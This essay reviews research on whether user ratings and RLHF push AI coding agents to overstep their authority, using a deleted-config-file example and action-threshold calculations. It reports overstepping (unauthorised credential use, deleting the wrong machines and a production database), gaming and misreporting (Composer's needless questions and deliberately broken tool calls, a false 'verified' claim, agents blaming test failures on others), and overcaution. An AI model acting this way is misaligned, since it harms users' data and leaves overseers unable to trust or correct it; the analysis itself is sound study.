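# Does user feedback teach AI agents to overstep? How people judge initiative and what preference models learn from it

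## How an agent's initiative is judged and turned into training

An AI agent is a language model that can carry out tasks using tools such as a command line, a mailbox or a web browser. People seldom spell out every step of a task, so an agent often has to choose between going further than its instructions and stopping to ask. Companies train agents partly on people's judgments of earlier work, and one hypothesis is that this training pushes agents towards risky initiative. According to this hypothesis, users reward overstepping when the result is good and punish it only when the result is bad, but they complain mildly about too much caution nearly every time.

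Suppose a user asks a coding agent, which can read, edit and run code on the user's machine, to fix a failing test (a short program that checks whether other code behaves as it should). The agent finds the fault in a function and can correct it. It also finds a configuration file, which stores settings for other programs. Nothing in the project appears to refer to this file, and the agent considers deleting it.

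If the agent deletes the file and nothing else uses it, the user gets a passing test and a slightly tidier project, and the hypothesis predicts approval, or at least no objection. But if a monthly billing job reads the file, the same deletion breaks the billing, and the hypothesis predicts anger. If the agent instead asks whether it may delete the file, the hypothesis predicts mild irritation, because the user wanted the test fixed. The agent might also stop with the test still failing because it cannot tell what the file is for. The user would then be expected to complain, but with much less anger than over the billing. The agent has the same information in both deletions, and the user's reaction depends on whether the billing job reads the file, which the agent does not know.

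An agent does not always have to choose between acting and asking. It can also fix the function, leave the file alone and mention the file in its closing message. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, recommends something similar. A model fixing one bug should point out other bugs it notices, but need not fix them.

### Overreach is a matter of authority

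*Initiative* means any step an agent takes that the user did not explicitly request. Much of it is welcome. A request to fix a test, for example, plainly implies opening the faulty function and rerunning the test after the change. *Scope* is what the request authorises, whether the user stated it or a reader would reasonably infer it. *Overreach* is acting beyond that scope, whether or not the result is good. An agent asked to fix a test overreaches if it deletes the configuration file, because that removes settings unrelated to the test. *Underreach* is stopping or asking when the request had already authorised the agent to act, such as asking permission to edit the faulty function.

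The wording of the request can change whether an action counts as overreach. If the user had written "fix the test and clear out anything we no longer use", the deletion would be within scope, and the broken billing would be a mistake made while doing authorised work. Overreach depends on what the user authorised, not on whether the result was good or bad.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, takes the same position. It divides scope into the sub-goals that a model may pursue, the side effects that the user accepts (money, time, access to data) and the points at which the model must pause for approval. Its list of side effects includes deleting files on a user's computer. The model must ask for a wider scope before it acts outside the current one, even if the act seems to serve the user's interest.

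*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user called Emily, who asks her agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. By the time the agent returns its suggestions, it has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. The deleted emails were promotions, so Emily has lost nothing important, but the agent has still made a decision that belonged to her. In the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built on this idea, each task has a list of criteria for completing it and a separate list of actions that the user did not authorise. They score every run against each list independently, so an agent can be found to have both finished the job and overreached. They also do not treat an agent's technical ability to delete files as permission to delete them.

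*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a coding agent's action as "overeager" if it meets two conditions. The user's prompt does not authorise the action, explicitly or implicitly, and the action either changes something in the environment or reads from a sensitive place, such as the folder where a machine keeps its access keys. The definition does not depend on what happens afterwards, so an unauthorised deletion is overeager whether it turns out to be harmless or disastrous.

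A user who is pleased with the tidier project has not thereby approved the deletion, because they never had the chance to refuse it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, likewise distinguishes what a user prefers from what the task authorises. The study also counts an action outside the original request as overreach even if the participant approved it when asked. That seems too strict as a general rule. On OpenAI's account, an explicit yes widens the scope, so an agent that asks before deleting the file and gets a yes has done nothing wrong.

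Both companies treat underreach as a fault as well. Anthropic lists needless check-ins on simple agentic tasks among the habits that make Claude annoying and less useful. OpenAI also worries that if an agent's scope is so narrow that it must confirm trivial steps, users will get used to confirming everything. The agent did need permission for the deletion, so its question about the configuration file is not underreach, but it interrupts the user about as much as a needless question would. A user who dislikes interruptions may well mark both down, and the feedback would then penalise questions that keep an agent within its scope.

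### What the judge has seen

People can judge an agent's initiative by its result only if they have seen enough of that result, and how much they have seen by the time they judge varies with the kind of feedback.

The simplest kind of feedback is a button. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT as a training signal in an April 2025 update, which it withdrew within days because the model had become too eager to please (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). Coding tools have similar buttons. In *Wink*, Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed sessions that developers at Meta had marked with "Dislike", and one of the faults they found was "Unrequested Changes", meaning edits outside the request. So at least some overreach gets a dislike. But the category includes both harmless extra edits and edits that the user had to revert, so it doesn't show whether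 developers objected to the overstepping itself or to the damage. A user who presses a button at the end of a session has also seen only the immediate result. In the running example, the user has seen the test pass but hasn't seen what happens to the billing job at the end of the month.

Companies also pay people to compare two responses to the same request and pick the better one. These raters work in a controlled setting, and, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an introductory textbook, points out, the method assumes that their choices mirror what actual users want. A rater knows only what the record of the run shows. If the record ends with a passing test, the rater can see that much, but the project belongs to somebody else and the rater will not be around when the billing job fails. Such a person might judge the decision on its merits, having little else to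 go on. Or the passing test might be enough to persuade the rater that all went well. (OpenAI also collects side-by-side preferences from ordinary users when it tries out a new model on a small number of them, and those people do have a stake in the answer.)

The remaining kind is what Lambert calls implicit feedback, which users give without intending to when they ask for a new answer, close the tab or write an angry message. With a coding agent, the developer can record whether the user keeps an edit, undoes it or sends an annoyed follow-up. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a code editor, already trains its Composer model on live user responses. These signals depend more on results than feedback buttons or paid comparisons do, because people undo what they find to be broken. But inattention can look like approval.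 If an agent deletes a file and the user never notices, the deletion stands and looks the same as one the user was happy with.

Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. In that time, a user can discover that a program no longer starts, but not that a monthly job has lost its settings. Overreach that causes harm later will therefore tend to enter the training data as a success, even when every user judges honestly and would be angry if they knew about the harm.

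### From judgments to training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, turns judgments like these into changes in a model's behaviour. Trainers start with a model that has learned to predict text from a large body of writing. They train it on good responses, written by people or existing models, until it answers requests roughly as they want. They then collect comparisons, in which a person chooses between two responses to the same request. They use these choices to train a *preference model*, a second model that reads a request and a response and outputs a score, which should be higher for responses people would prefer. Finally, they give the first model new requests, score its responses, and adjust it to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI says that for ChatGPT this last step uses several reward signals at once, and that their relative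 weights shape the model's behaviour. Direct user feedback, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, can be added as another reward signal.

An agent's "response" is its whole run, including every file it opened, every command it ran, and its closing message. The standard design gives all of this a single score. If raters score a run highly because it fixed a test, that score also rewards a deletion the agent made in the same run.

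The formula that connects scores with choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have had since 1952. Write *r*(A) and *r*(B) for the scores of two responses. The probability that a judge prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose run A, in which the agent fixed the test and deleted the file, scores 1.5, and run B, in which it fixed the test and asked about the file, scores 0.5. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 judges in 100 would choose A. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same prediction because only the difference matters, as Lambert notes. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 gives about 0.88.

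Trainers work backward from the raters' choices to the scores. For each comparison they compute a penalty, −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)), which is small when the preference model scores the chosen response well above the rejected one and large when it scores it well below. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The trainers adjust the preference model to minimize the average penalty over all comparisons. If 73 raters in 100 choose A, the average penalty for that pair is lowest when A's score is about 1 higher than B's.

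That one difference combines everything that influenced the raters, such as pleasure at the agent's initiative, relief at not having to answer a question, or the way the closing message described the deletion. *Lecture 8*, which accompanies Lambert's book, lists this as one of the weaknesses of the method, which reduces people's preferences to one number even though they have many dimensions and shift with context and framing.

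Much of the training of coding agents involves no such human judgment. Jackson and colleagues describe simulated coding environments as the primary training ground for models like Composer, and there a program can assign the reward by checking whether the tests pass. The agent in the running example would then earn full reward whether or not it deleted the file, unless one of the tests loaded it. Qu and colleagues similarly note that on benchmarks scored by unit tests, a run that destroys a project's live credentials can still pass in full because the task appears to have succeeded. An agent that stops to ask, however, leaves the test failing and earns nothing if the simulation contains nobody to answer. Training on automatic tests can therefore favour acting over asking without any user feedback, so overreach in a finished agent is not by itself evidence that user feedback taught it.

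### Three separable claims

The hypothesis consists of three claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. No known study tests all three together on AI agents, so evidence for one should not count as evidence for the others.

1. *People judge overreach by its result.* Two users whose agents deleted the same sort of file on the same information would react differently if only one of them lost the billing. (Psychologists speak of outcome bias when people judge a decision by a result that the decider could not have foreseen.) The claim is false if users object to the harmless deletion about as strongly as to the harmful one.

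2. *People penalise underreach steadily.* A needless question or halt draws a small complaint nearly every time, and nothing that happens later cancels it, since the user rarely learns what the caution prevented. The claim is false if users tolerate or welcome such questions. It also does no work in the larger argument if they grumble in ways that never reach the training data.

3. *Training passes both habits on to the agent.* For this the judgments have to reach the reward, and no other signal may outweigh them. The balance must also come out in favour of acting. If failures are common enough, or users punish them hard enough, the same two habits would teach an agent caution.

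## The case that user feedback rewards overreach

The argument rests on four premises. Users welcome an agent's initiative when it works, or don't notice it. Failures are rare, and many come to light only after the user has rated the work. A thumbs-down counts the same for a nuisance and a disaster. Every needless question annoys the user. If all four hold, an agent trained to earn good ratings should often act even when it has little reason to think the action is safe. How confident the agent must be before acting depends on the sizes of the rewards, and a feature in a code editor shows how to calculate it.

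### The action threshold

Cursor's editor has a feature called Tab, which predicts a developer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. The developer presses the Tab key to accept it. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the model should sometimes show nothing. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how they trained the model on developers' responses. In their example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive exactly when *p* is above 25%. A model that maximises this reward will therefore make a suggestion only when it estimates at least a 25% chance of acceptance. (Cursor's real reward is more complicated and also takes account of the size of the suggestion.)

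The same calculation applies to an agent that can either take a step or ask first. Let a success earn *a*, a failure cost *b* and a question cost *u*. Acting earns more than asking when

*pa* − (1 − *p*)*b* > −*u*, which rearranges to *p* > (*b* − *u*)/(*a* + *b*).

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*, the chance of success above which acting earns more reward than asking. With Cursor's numbers and *u* = 0, the threshold is again 25%. A larger penalty for failure raises the threshold, and a larger penalty for asking lowers it.

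Suppose the agent deciding whether to delete the configuration file scores 1 for a good result, −1 for a bad one, and −0.2 for asking a question, because questions irritate the user a little. The threshold for acting is then a chance of success of 0.8/2, or 40%. The agent would score higher on average by deleting the file than by asking, even if it thought there was a 55% chance that another program used it.

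If the broken billing does 20 times as much harm as a successful deletion does good (*b* = 20), the threshold is 19.8/21, or about 94%. When the chance of success is between 40% and 94%, deleting the file gets a higher average rating than asking, even though asking is better for the user. At 80%, for example, deleting the file gets an average rating of 0.6 but leaves the user 3.2 worse off on average, compared with 0.2 for a question.

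Training on developers' responses made Tab more reserved. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and developers accepted those it made at a 28% higher rate. So user feedback can teach a model to hold back. But a developer sees each Tab suggestion before it takes effect, and a bad one usually distracts them only for a moment. The case that feedback rewards overreach depends on agents' actions differing in both respects.

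### When initiative works

Users say little when an assistant does well. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google developers and the company's internal coding assistant. The researchers used a language model to classify the tone of each follow-up message, as a possible sign of what the developer thought of the previous answer. About 7% of all the developers' messages were negative, 1% were positive and 75% were neutral. The rest were opening messages, with no previous answer to react to. Developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on only 0.6% of turns. The paper suggests that people often have to object to get a better answer, while praise gets them nothing.

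This supports the idea that success passes unnoticed, but it also weakens the argument. If success earns nothing, then *a* = 0, and the threshold in the file example rises from 40% to 80%. An agent would still act when its initiative was very likely to work, but it would ask when success was less certain. The argument is stronger if designers count silence as approval, for instance by rewarding every edit the developer leaves in place. Designers can also count silence as rejection. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source training system for code completion that records a rejection if the developer has not pressed Tab within 10 seconds.

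A case in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report on that family of models, shows how overreach could earn approval. An OpenAI employee asked GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data pipeline running. When one job could not read its files, the model searched hidden folders for saved credentials, copied them to another machine and relaunched the job. The employee had not authorised this use of the credentials, and an automated monitor flagged it. If the relaunched job worked, a user who checked only whether the pipeline was running would have had no complaint.

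The premise would be false if users who knew that an agent had exceeded its scope objected even when the action worked. Data on tone cannot show whether they do, because most of the messages that Nam and colleagues classified had nothing to do with overreach.

### Failures that are rare or come late

OpenAI simulated the use of GPT-5.6 Sol on its staff's coding work and looked for misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without asking, that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, a news article, gives the highest rate on OpenAI's chart as 0.00251, or about one task in 400. Serious misbehaviour is therefore rare among all tasks, but the rate does not show how often initiative fails. Measuring that would require counting every unrequested step, including the harmless ones.

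The risk of a rare failure also doesn't by itself make initiative a mistake. If deleting the file goes wrong one time in 1,000, it succeeds 99.9% of the time, which is above even the 94% threshold. Asking would be better only if failure was at least about 1,200 times as bad as success was good. Some losses may be that large. Qu and colleagues cite a 2026 case in which a Cursor agent erased the production database of PocketOS, a software business, along with the backup stored beside it.

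A one-in-1,000 disaster can also stay out of the data for a long time. The chance that it has happened at least once in *n* sessions is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which passes 50% at 693 sessions and 95% at about 3,000. Even then, it enters the data only if somebody rates the session. The Google developers rated something in about 2% of their conversations. If users rated 2% of agent sessions, and rated disasters no more often than anything else, a company would need about 150,000 sessions for a 95% chance of having at least one rated disaster.

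Angry users are probably more likely to leave feedback, and a company with a popular agent may soon reach 150,000 sessions. But even if every disaster gets a thumbs-down, the average reward barely changes. If success earns 1 and failure earns −1, a one-in-1,000 chance of disaster lowers the average reward for acting from 1 to 0.998, which is still well above the −0.2 for asking.

Failures that surface only after the rating, like the broken billing, give the argument more support. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) defines a failure as invisible if the user does not catch it or react to it. Such a user may seem satisfied and even thank the AI. In an example from Qu and colleagues, the user asks an agent to tidy a small directory. One file looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of the passwords and keys for a live system. Three of the four coding agents deleted it.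 The user would see a tidier directory and might not discover the loss until somebody needed the keys.

An agent that knew it had made a mistake could warn the user before the user rated its work, but two recent benchmarks suggest that coding agents seldom know. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents develop software features over several stages, and in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agent never noticed the earlier error. When tests were still failing at the end of a stage, the agent usually said that the failure was unrelated to its work or predated it. *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (2026) used real software changes that had introduced a defect, and the tests from the later fix. Agents could often repair a defect once they knew about it, but were much less reliable at foreseeing it while writing the change.

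The closing message can mislead the user too. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol updated a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified when the model knew it had not been. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) notes that earlier research on conversation logs identified false reports through developers' corrections. A count made this way would miss reports that fooled the developer.

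To include unnoticed failures in the threshold, let *d* be the share of failures that users have noticed by the time they rate. They rate the other failures as successes, so a failure earns (1 − *d*)*a* − *db* on average. Acting then pays when

*p* > 1 − (*a* + *u*)/(*d*(*a* + *b*)).

If users notice every failure, *d* = 1 and this is the same as the earlier formula. If they notice only half, then in the file example even an action that is certain to fail scores 0 on average, because half of its ratings are 1 and half are −1. Asking scores −0.2, so acting scores higher on average than asking, however likely the action is to fail.

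The next table shows how the threshold changes with the share of failures that users notice. A success adds 1 and a question subtracts 0.2 throughout.

| Failures noticed before the rating | Threshold if a noticed failure costs 1 | Threshold if a noticed failure costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40% | 94% |
| 80% | 25% | 93% |
| 60% | 0% | 90% |
| 50% | none: acting always pays | 89% |

Unnoticed failures encourage overreach mainly when the penalty for failure is small. If that penalty matched the true harm of 20, the agent would still need to be 89% sure before acting, even if users missed half of the failures.

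The size of *d* has to be measured empirically, and the two benchmarks do not measure it because they test what agents notice rather than what users notice. The premise would be false if users found most failures before giving feedback, or if companies waited for late failures to appear and then corrected the ratings.

### One thumbs-down for every failure

A thumbs-down button has no setting for how bad the failure was. A user who has lost a month's billing and a user who dislikes a variable name both press it once. *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of the obstacles to giving chatbots useful feedback, says that RLHF systems still learn mostly from coarse signals of this kind, such as thumbs ratings and comparisons of whole responses. (A preference model trained on comparisons can lose severity as well, since a rater's choice does not record how much worse the rejected response was.)

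An angry message contains more information than a button click, but a scoring system may discard most of it. Nam and colleagues scored a negative message −0.5 and an extremely negative one −1, so a furious message about a lost database counts only twice as much as an ordinary complaint. They designed the scale to find conversations worth studying, though they also suggest using it to select training data.

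The argument depends heavily on this premise, which lowers the threshold from 94% to 40%. The premise would be false if companies weighted failures by the harm done, which they have the means to do. OpenAI's monitor already grades misaligned actions by severity from 0 to 4. The company also trained GPT-5.6 specifically to avoid overwriting users' work. Such training can penalise destructive actions heavily even if no user ever reports one.

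### The price of a question

Questions are likely to score badly because raters often don't see what they lead to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, speculate that this is why language models tend to guess what an ambiguous request means. Raters who judge a single reply may prefer a complete answer that presumes too much over a question that leaves the work undone.

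The study tested a different way of collecting preferences. Simulated users answered the model's clarifying question, then judged the question by whether the model's next reply gave them the answer they wanted. Across three small language models, this training improved a combined measure of the answers' accuracy and completeness by 4 to 5 percent over the standard method. It also helped the models judge when a question was necessary. The results show that the same question can earn a different reward if it is judged later. However, the test used short factual questions and simulated users, so it doesn't measure how much real people dislike being interrupted by an agent.

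Suppose the user knows whether anything needs the configuration file. The agent asks, deletes the file only if it is safe, and receives one rating at the end. Asking now scores *pa* − *u* on average instead of −*u*, because the user still gets the tidier project whenever the file is unused. Acting without asking scores better only when *p* > 1 − *u*/*b*. With a penalty of 1 for failure and 0.2 for a question, the threshold doubles from 40% to 80%.

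Even users who welcome questions could end up with an agent that acts too readily if their feedback ignores severity. If users did not mind questions, and the rating still came straight after the question, the threshold would be 50%. If they liked questions enough to give each one a reward of 0.2, it would be 60%. Both are far below the 94% that the true harm of the broken billing justifies.

The premise would be false if needless questions drew no penalty, or if an agent could gain by asking them. At least one agent has gained this way. Cursor's Composer learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions, according to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's work on the model. OpenAI tests whether its models similarly seek confirmation to avoid work when the task is clear and no policy requires them to ask.

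The formula also omits the option to fix the test, leave the file alone and mention it in the closing message. Suppose this earns the full reward of 1, and a successful deletion adds a bonus of 0.1 for tidiness. A deletion that breaks the billing still makes the total rating −1. The agent should then delete the file only if *p* > 2/2.1, or about 95%, even though the ratings ignore severity. If users notice the failures, feedback gives an agent little reason to take risks for an optional extra.

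The pressure is much greater when the agent cannot finish the task within its scope. In another of OpenAI's cases, a user authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a remote server). The model could not find them where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking. It stopped the programs running on them and removed working copies of code, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine might be lost. Stopping to ask would have left the job undone, so the model faced the choice the formula describes.

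### Warnings from researchers and laboratories

Nobody appears to have published the full argument about agents, but several researchers have raised similar concerns. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) considers a rater who must choose between the best path for a perfect agent and a more cautious path that is better for an imperfect one. A rater who overestimates the agent prefers the first, and the result can be catastrophic if the trained agent turns out to be imperfect. This is another way feedback can reward too much risk, and it doesn't require raters to judge by results.

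*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) reports experiments in which models were trained to win approval in simulated conversations. Although the models already had safety training, they learned harmful ways to get positive feedback. Some learned to target particular users while behaving normally with most others. However, the experiments concern manipulation in conversation, and an agent can overstep, for example by deleting too many files, without manipulating anyone.

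The closest evidence from real ratings comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and looked for those that might distort a user's beliefs or values, or in which the user handed over a personal decision, such as what to write to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The researchers warn that this "could create problematic incentives if such feedback is used to train preference models".

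Ratings were well below average when the conversation showed that the user had already acted on the AI's words in a way that did not reflect their own wishes. Some had sent a message the AI drafted and immediately regretted it. This resembles the predicted pattern, in which users approve at first and get angry after a bad result. But the researchers identified these cases partly by the users' expressions of regret, so low ratings are to be expected. The study also concerns advice users had asked for, not steps an agent took without permission.

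Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a preference model had learned the same tendency. They generated up to 32 responses to each of 360 invented prompts and used a standard Anthropic preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to select the best. Users' thumbs ratings had favoured these conversations, but selecting responses with the preference model did not change the share of harmful ones much.

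Some ratings never reach training. According to Anthropic's *Data usage* page, the company cannot train models on answers to the pop-up survey in Claude Code, its coding agent, and by default does not train on business customers' code and prompts. Feedback that does reach training may also teach models less than the argument implies. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to improve models with the feedback in users' follow-up messages. Using the content of those messages helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

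OpenAI attributes overreach in GPT-5.6 Sol to the model's eagerness to finish the task and its habit of treating actions as allowed unless the user has clearly forbidden them, and suspects that its greater persistence also contributes. OpenAI does not mention user ratings. An agent with a low action threshold would behave like this, but so would one trained on automatic tests that reward only finished work. OpenAI reports significantly fewer misaligned and potentially destructive actions from its later model, GPT-6 Astra, in realistic browsing and office tasks, so developers can reduce overreach, whatever causes it.

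## Two opposing cases: feedback teaches caution, or judging by results is fair

The argument that feedback rewards overreach faces two objections. The first is that feedback makes agents too cautious, because nobody can blame an agent for damage it avoided by asking. The second is that users are right to judge an agent by its results, and that training on these judgments will lead it to take about the right amount of risk.

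### How Composer learned to ask instead of edit

The best evidence that feedback teaches caution comes from Cursor, which trains its Composer coding model partly on users' responses. Jackson and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor releases a version of the model, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model to earn more of them, and tests the new version for faults before releasing it. The method seems to work. When Cursor tried it on Composer 1.5 and compared versions on live users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%.

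Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. A bad edit could lower the reward, but a clarifying question left no code to judge, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. Cursor wants the model to ask when a request is ambiguous. But Jackson and colleagues write that, because of a quirk in the reward, "the incentive never reverses", and the model would have edited less and less if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the falling editing rate and changed the reward to stabilise it.

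If asking a question carries no penalty, *u* = 0 in the formula for the action threshold, (*b* − *u*)/(*a* + *b*). With the ratings from the file example, this raises the threshold only from 40% to 50%.

A threshold of 50% would not make editing collapse, because the agent would still make every edit it expected to succeed. Jackson and colleagues do not give the formula for their reward, but there are at least two possible explanations for the steeper fall. One is that good edits earned very little. If a good edit earned 0.1 and a bad edit lost 1, for example, the threshold would be 91%. Another is that the model received credit for edits it made after the user answered its question. If the answer removes the risk, acting without asking is better only when *p* > 1 − *u*/*b*, which is 100% when *u* = 0. The agent would then gain by asking even about an edit that was 99% certain to work.

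Composer also found a second way to avoid penalties. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, so that the failures didn't count. Cursor then began to treat broken calls as failures. In both cases the model exploited a gap in what the reward counted. Training on live feedback can therefore produce underreach, but the needless questions are no more evidence of what users prefer than the broken calls are.

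In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) varied the penalty for unnecessary caution. They trained a small language model on answerable questions and questions that lacked necessary information, rewarding it for answering the first kind correctly and for replying "I don't know" to the second. When an unnecessary "I don't know" carried no penalty, the model gave that reply to 36.2% of the answerable questions and got 46.1% of them right. When the penalty was as large as the reward for a correct answer, it gave that reply to only 20.4% and got 57.2% right.

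But the penalty also reduced the share of unanswerable questions the model declined, from 82.4% to 68.1%. When Liang and colleagues instead removed the unanswerable questions from this stage of training, so that "I don't know" never earned a reward, the model declined only 4.4% of them. Similar training can therefore make a model timid or reckless, depending on how it rewards caution. However, these models only answered questions, so their mistakes couldn't delete anything, as an agent's can.

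Developers can correct for too much caution if they look for it. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a fix for agents that answer questions by searching for information. Before the main training, the researchers measure how often the model answers each question correctly. If the average for a batch is 70%, they expect the agent to decline about 30% of those questions, and they reduce the reward for declining if it declines more than that.

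Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a test for the opposite fault, "eager editing", which checks whether the model leaves the code alone when the user has only asked a question. Cursor also gives less reward for long runs, and each extra step lowers the reward most on easy tasks. This discourages unnecessary work, but only slightly when that work is a single command that deletes a file. A falling editing rate is probably easier to notice than rare, harmful overreach, because every session shows whether the agent edited anything.

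### Blame for acting and blame for holding back

Psychology offers another reason to expect feedback to teach caution. Many people think it is worse to cause harm by acting than to allow the same harm by doing nothing, even if the intention is the same. Psychologists call this *omission bias*.

Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991), in *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, asked 57 students about a tennis player who wants his opponent to fall ill before a match. In some versions, the player recommends a salad dressing containing an ingredient the opponent is allergic to. In another, the opponent orders the dressing himself and the player says nothing. The opponent gets a stomach ache either way, but 65% of the students rated the silence as less immoral than the recommendation, and only one rated it as more immoral. In a second story, a witness to a car accident either lies to the police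 or keeps quiet, and 68% rated keeping quiet as less immoral. Most of the students who rated silence as less immoral in the tennis story explained that the player did more to cause the harm when he spoke.

*Omission bias*, a later replication with 313 participants, confirmed the effect. Different people judged the act and the omission, so the effect does not depend on seeing the two side by side.

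The action threshold also depends on how much credit people give for actions that turn out well. Spranca and colleagues described a railway worker who can switch a runaway train from one track to another, with two men working on one track and three on the other. Of 32 people, 21 ranked sending the train towards the three men as worse than letting it run towards them, and nobody ranked it as better. When the train ended up on the track with two men, ten people thought better of the worker for having switched it there, and nine thought worse of him. People blamed the worker more for acting when the result was bad, but didn't reliably give him more credit for acting when it was good. In the formula, this increases *b* without increasing *a*, so the threshold rises.

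Later work found a less consistent pattern for good outcomes. Baron and Ritov's *Reference points and omission bias* also found that people always judged acts more harshly than omissions when they led to the worse of two outcomes. When they led to the better outcome, the difference shrank or reversed, so people sometimes did give extra credit for successful action.

In *Status-quo and omission biases*, Ritov and Baron used stories in which things would change unless somebody acted. People still reacted more strongly to bad results that came from acting, so a dislike of change doesn't fully explain the bias. By analogy, users might blame an agent more if it cancels a scheduled clean-up and the disk fills than if it lets the clean-up run and loses a file.

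However, most of these people were judging as bystanders, whereas a user whose billing breaks is a victim. DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban compared the two roles in *The Omission Strategy* (2011), using a game played for real money. A "taker" had 15 seconds to take either 10 cents or 90 cents of another player's dollar. If time ran out, the taker got 85 cents and the owner was left with nothing, so both were worse off than if the taker had taken 90 cents.

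When a third player could fine the taker, the share of takers who let the time run out rose from 28% to 51%. Like Composer, many takers tried to avoid a penalty by not acting. The third players did fine them less, an average of 14 cents compared with 21 cents for taking the 90 cents. But the owners judged letting the time run out to be about as wrong as taking the money. If the same holds for agents, omission bias will affect the choices of paid raters, who have no stake in the project, more than the feedback of users who suffer the harm.

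Chatbots have shown the bias too. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that language models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. To look for the cause, the researchers compared versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. The version trained to be a chatbot showed the bias, but the version trained only to predict text did not, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). Maier attributes the bias to training on what the company and its users considered good behaviour.

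This fits the idea that human feedback teaches caution. But chatbots also go through safety training and learn from example answers, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these from the effect of users' ratings. The models were also giving advice, and a model that advises against acting in a moral dilemma may still delete files when given the tools.

Another, simpler reason to expect caution is that an unwanted edit is easier to see than a missed opportunity. A user reviewing an agent's changes can find and undo an edit they dislike. If the agent notices a second bug but neither fixes nor mentions it, the user may never know that the agent could have fixed it. In the running example, an agent that fixes the test and ignores the configuration file gives the user nothing to complain about.

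This protects the user only from optional extras. If holding back leaves the requested work unfinished, the user will notice a failing test at least as easily as an unwanted edit. Some overreach is also hard to see, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's unauthorised use of credentials, which an automated monitor caught. Feedback is therefore most likely to teach caution about optional changes that the user will review, and least likely to do so when an agent can get past an obstacle with a step the user won't see.

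### What a result reveals about an agent

People who defend judging by results can point out that users often have little other evidence. A user may not know how carefully an agent searched for references to a file before deleting it. If billing then breaks, the user has reason to suspect that the search was poor.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, explain when it is sound to judge a decision by its result. If the judge lacks information that the decision-maker had, a bad result can be evidence of a bad decision. Results are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to mislead the judge about what they knew. Coding agents sometimes report their work falsely, so a user has some reason to trust the result over the agent's closing message.

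A user who reacts strongly to a failure and hardly at all to a success may be responding sensibly, because a failure can be much stronger evidence about the agent. Suppose a careful agent breaks something in 2% of its deletions and a careless agent does so in 20%. A user who has no idea which kind they have starts with a 50% chance that their agent is careless. After one harmful deletion, that chance rises to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.02), or 91%. After one harmless deletion, it falls only to 0.80/(0.80 + 0.98), or 45%. Even after ten harmless deletions, there is still a 12% chance that the agent is careless.

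People can also learn from results about the risks of similar decisions in future. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck. You learn something from each draw if you don't know how many cards are red, but nothing if you know it is an ordinary deck and you replace the card each time. A company can learn from a broken billing job that programs outside a project often use its configuration files, and the next agent should take that into account.

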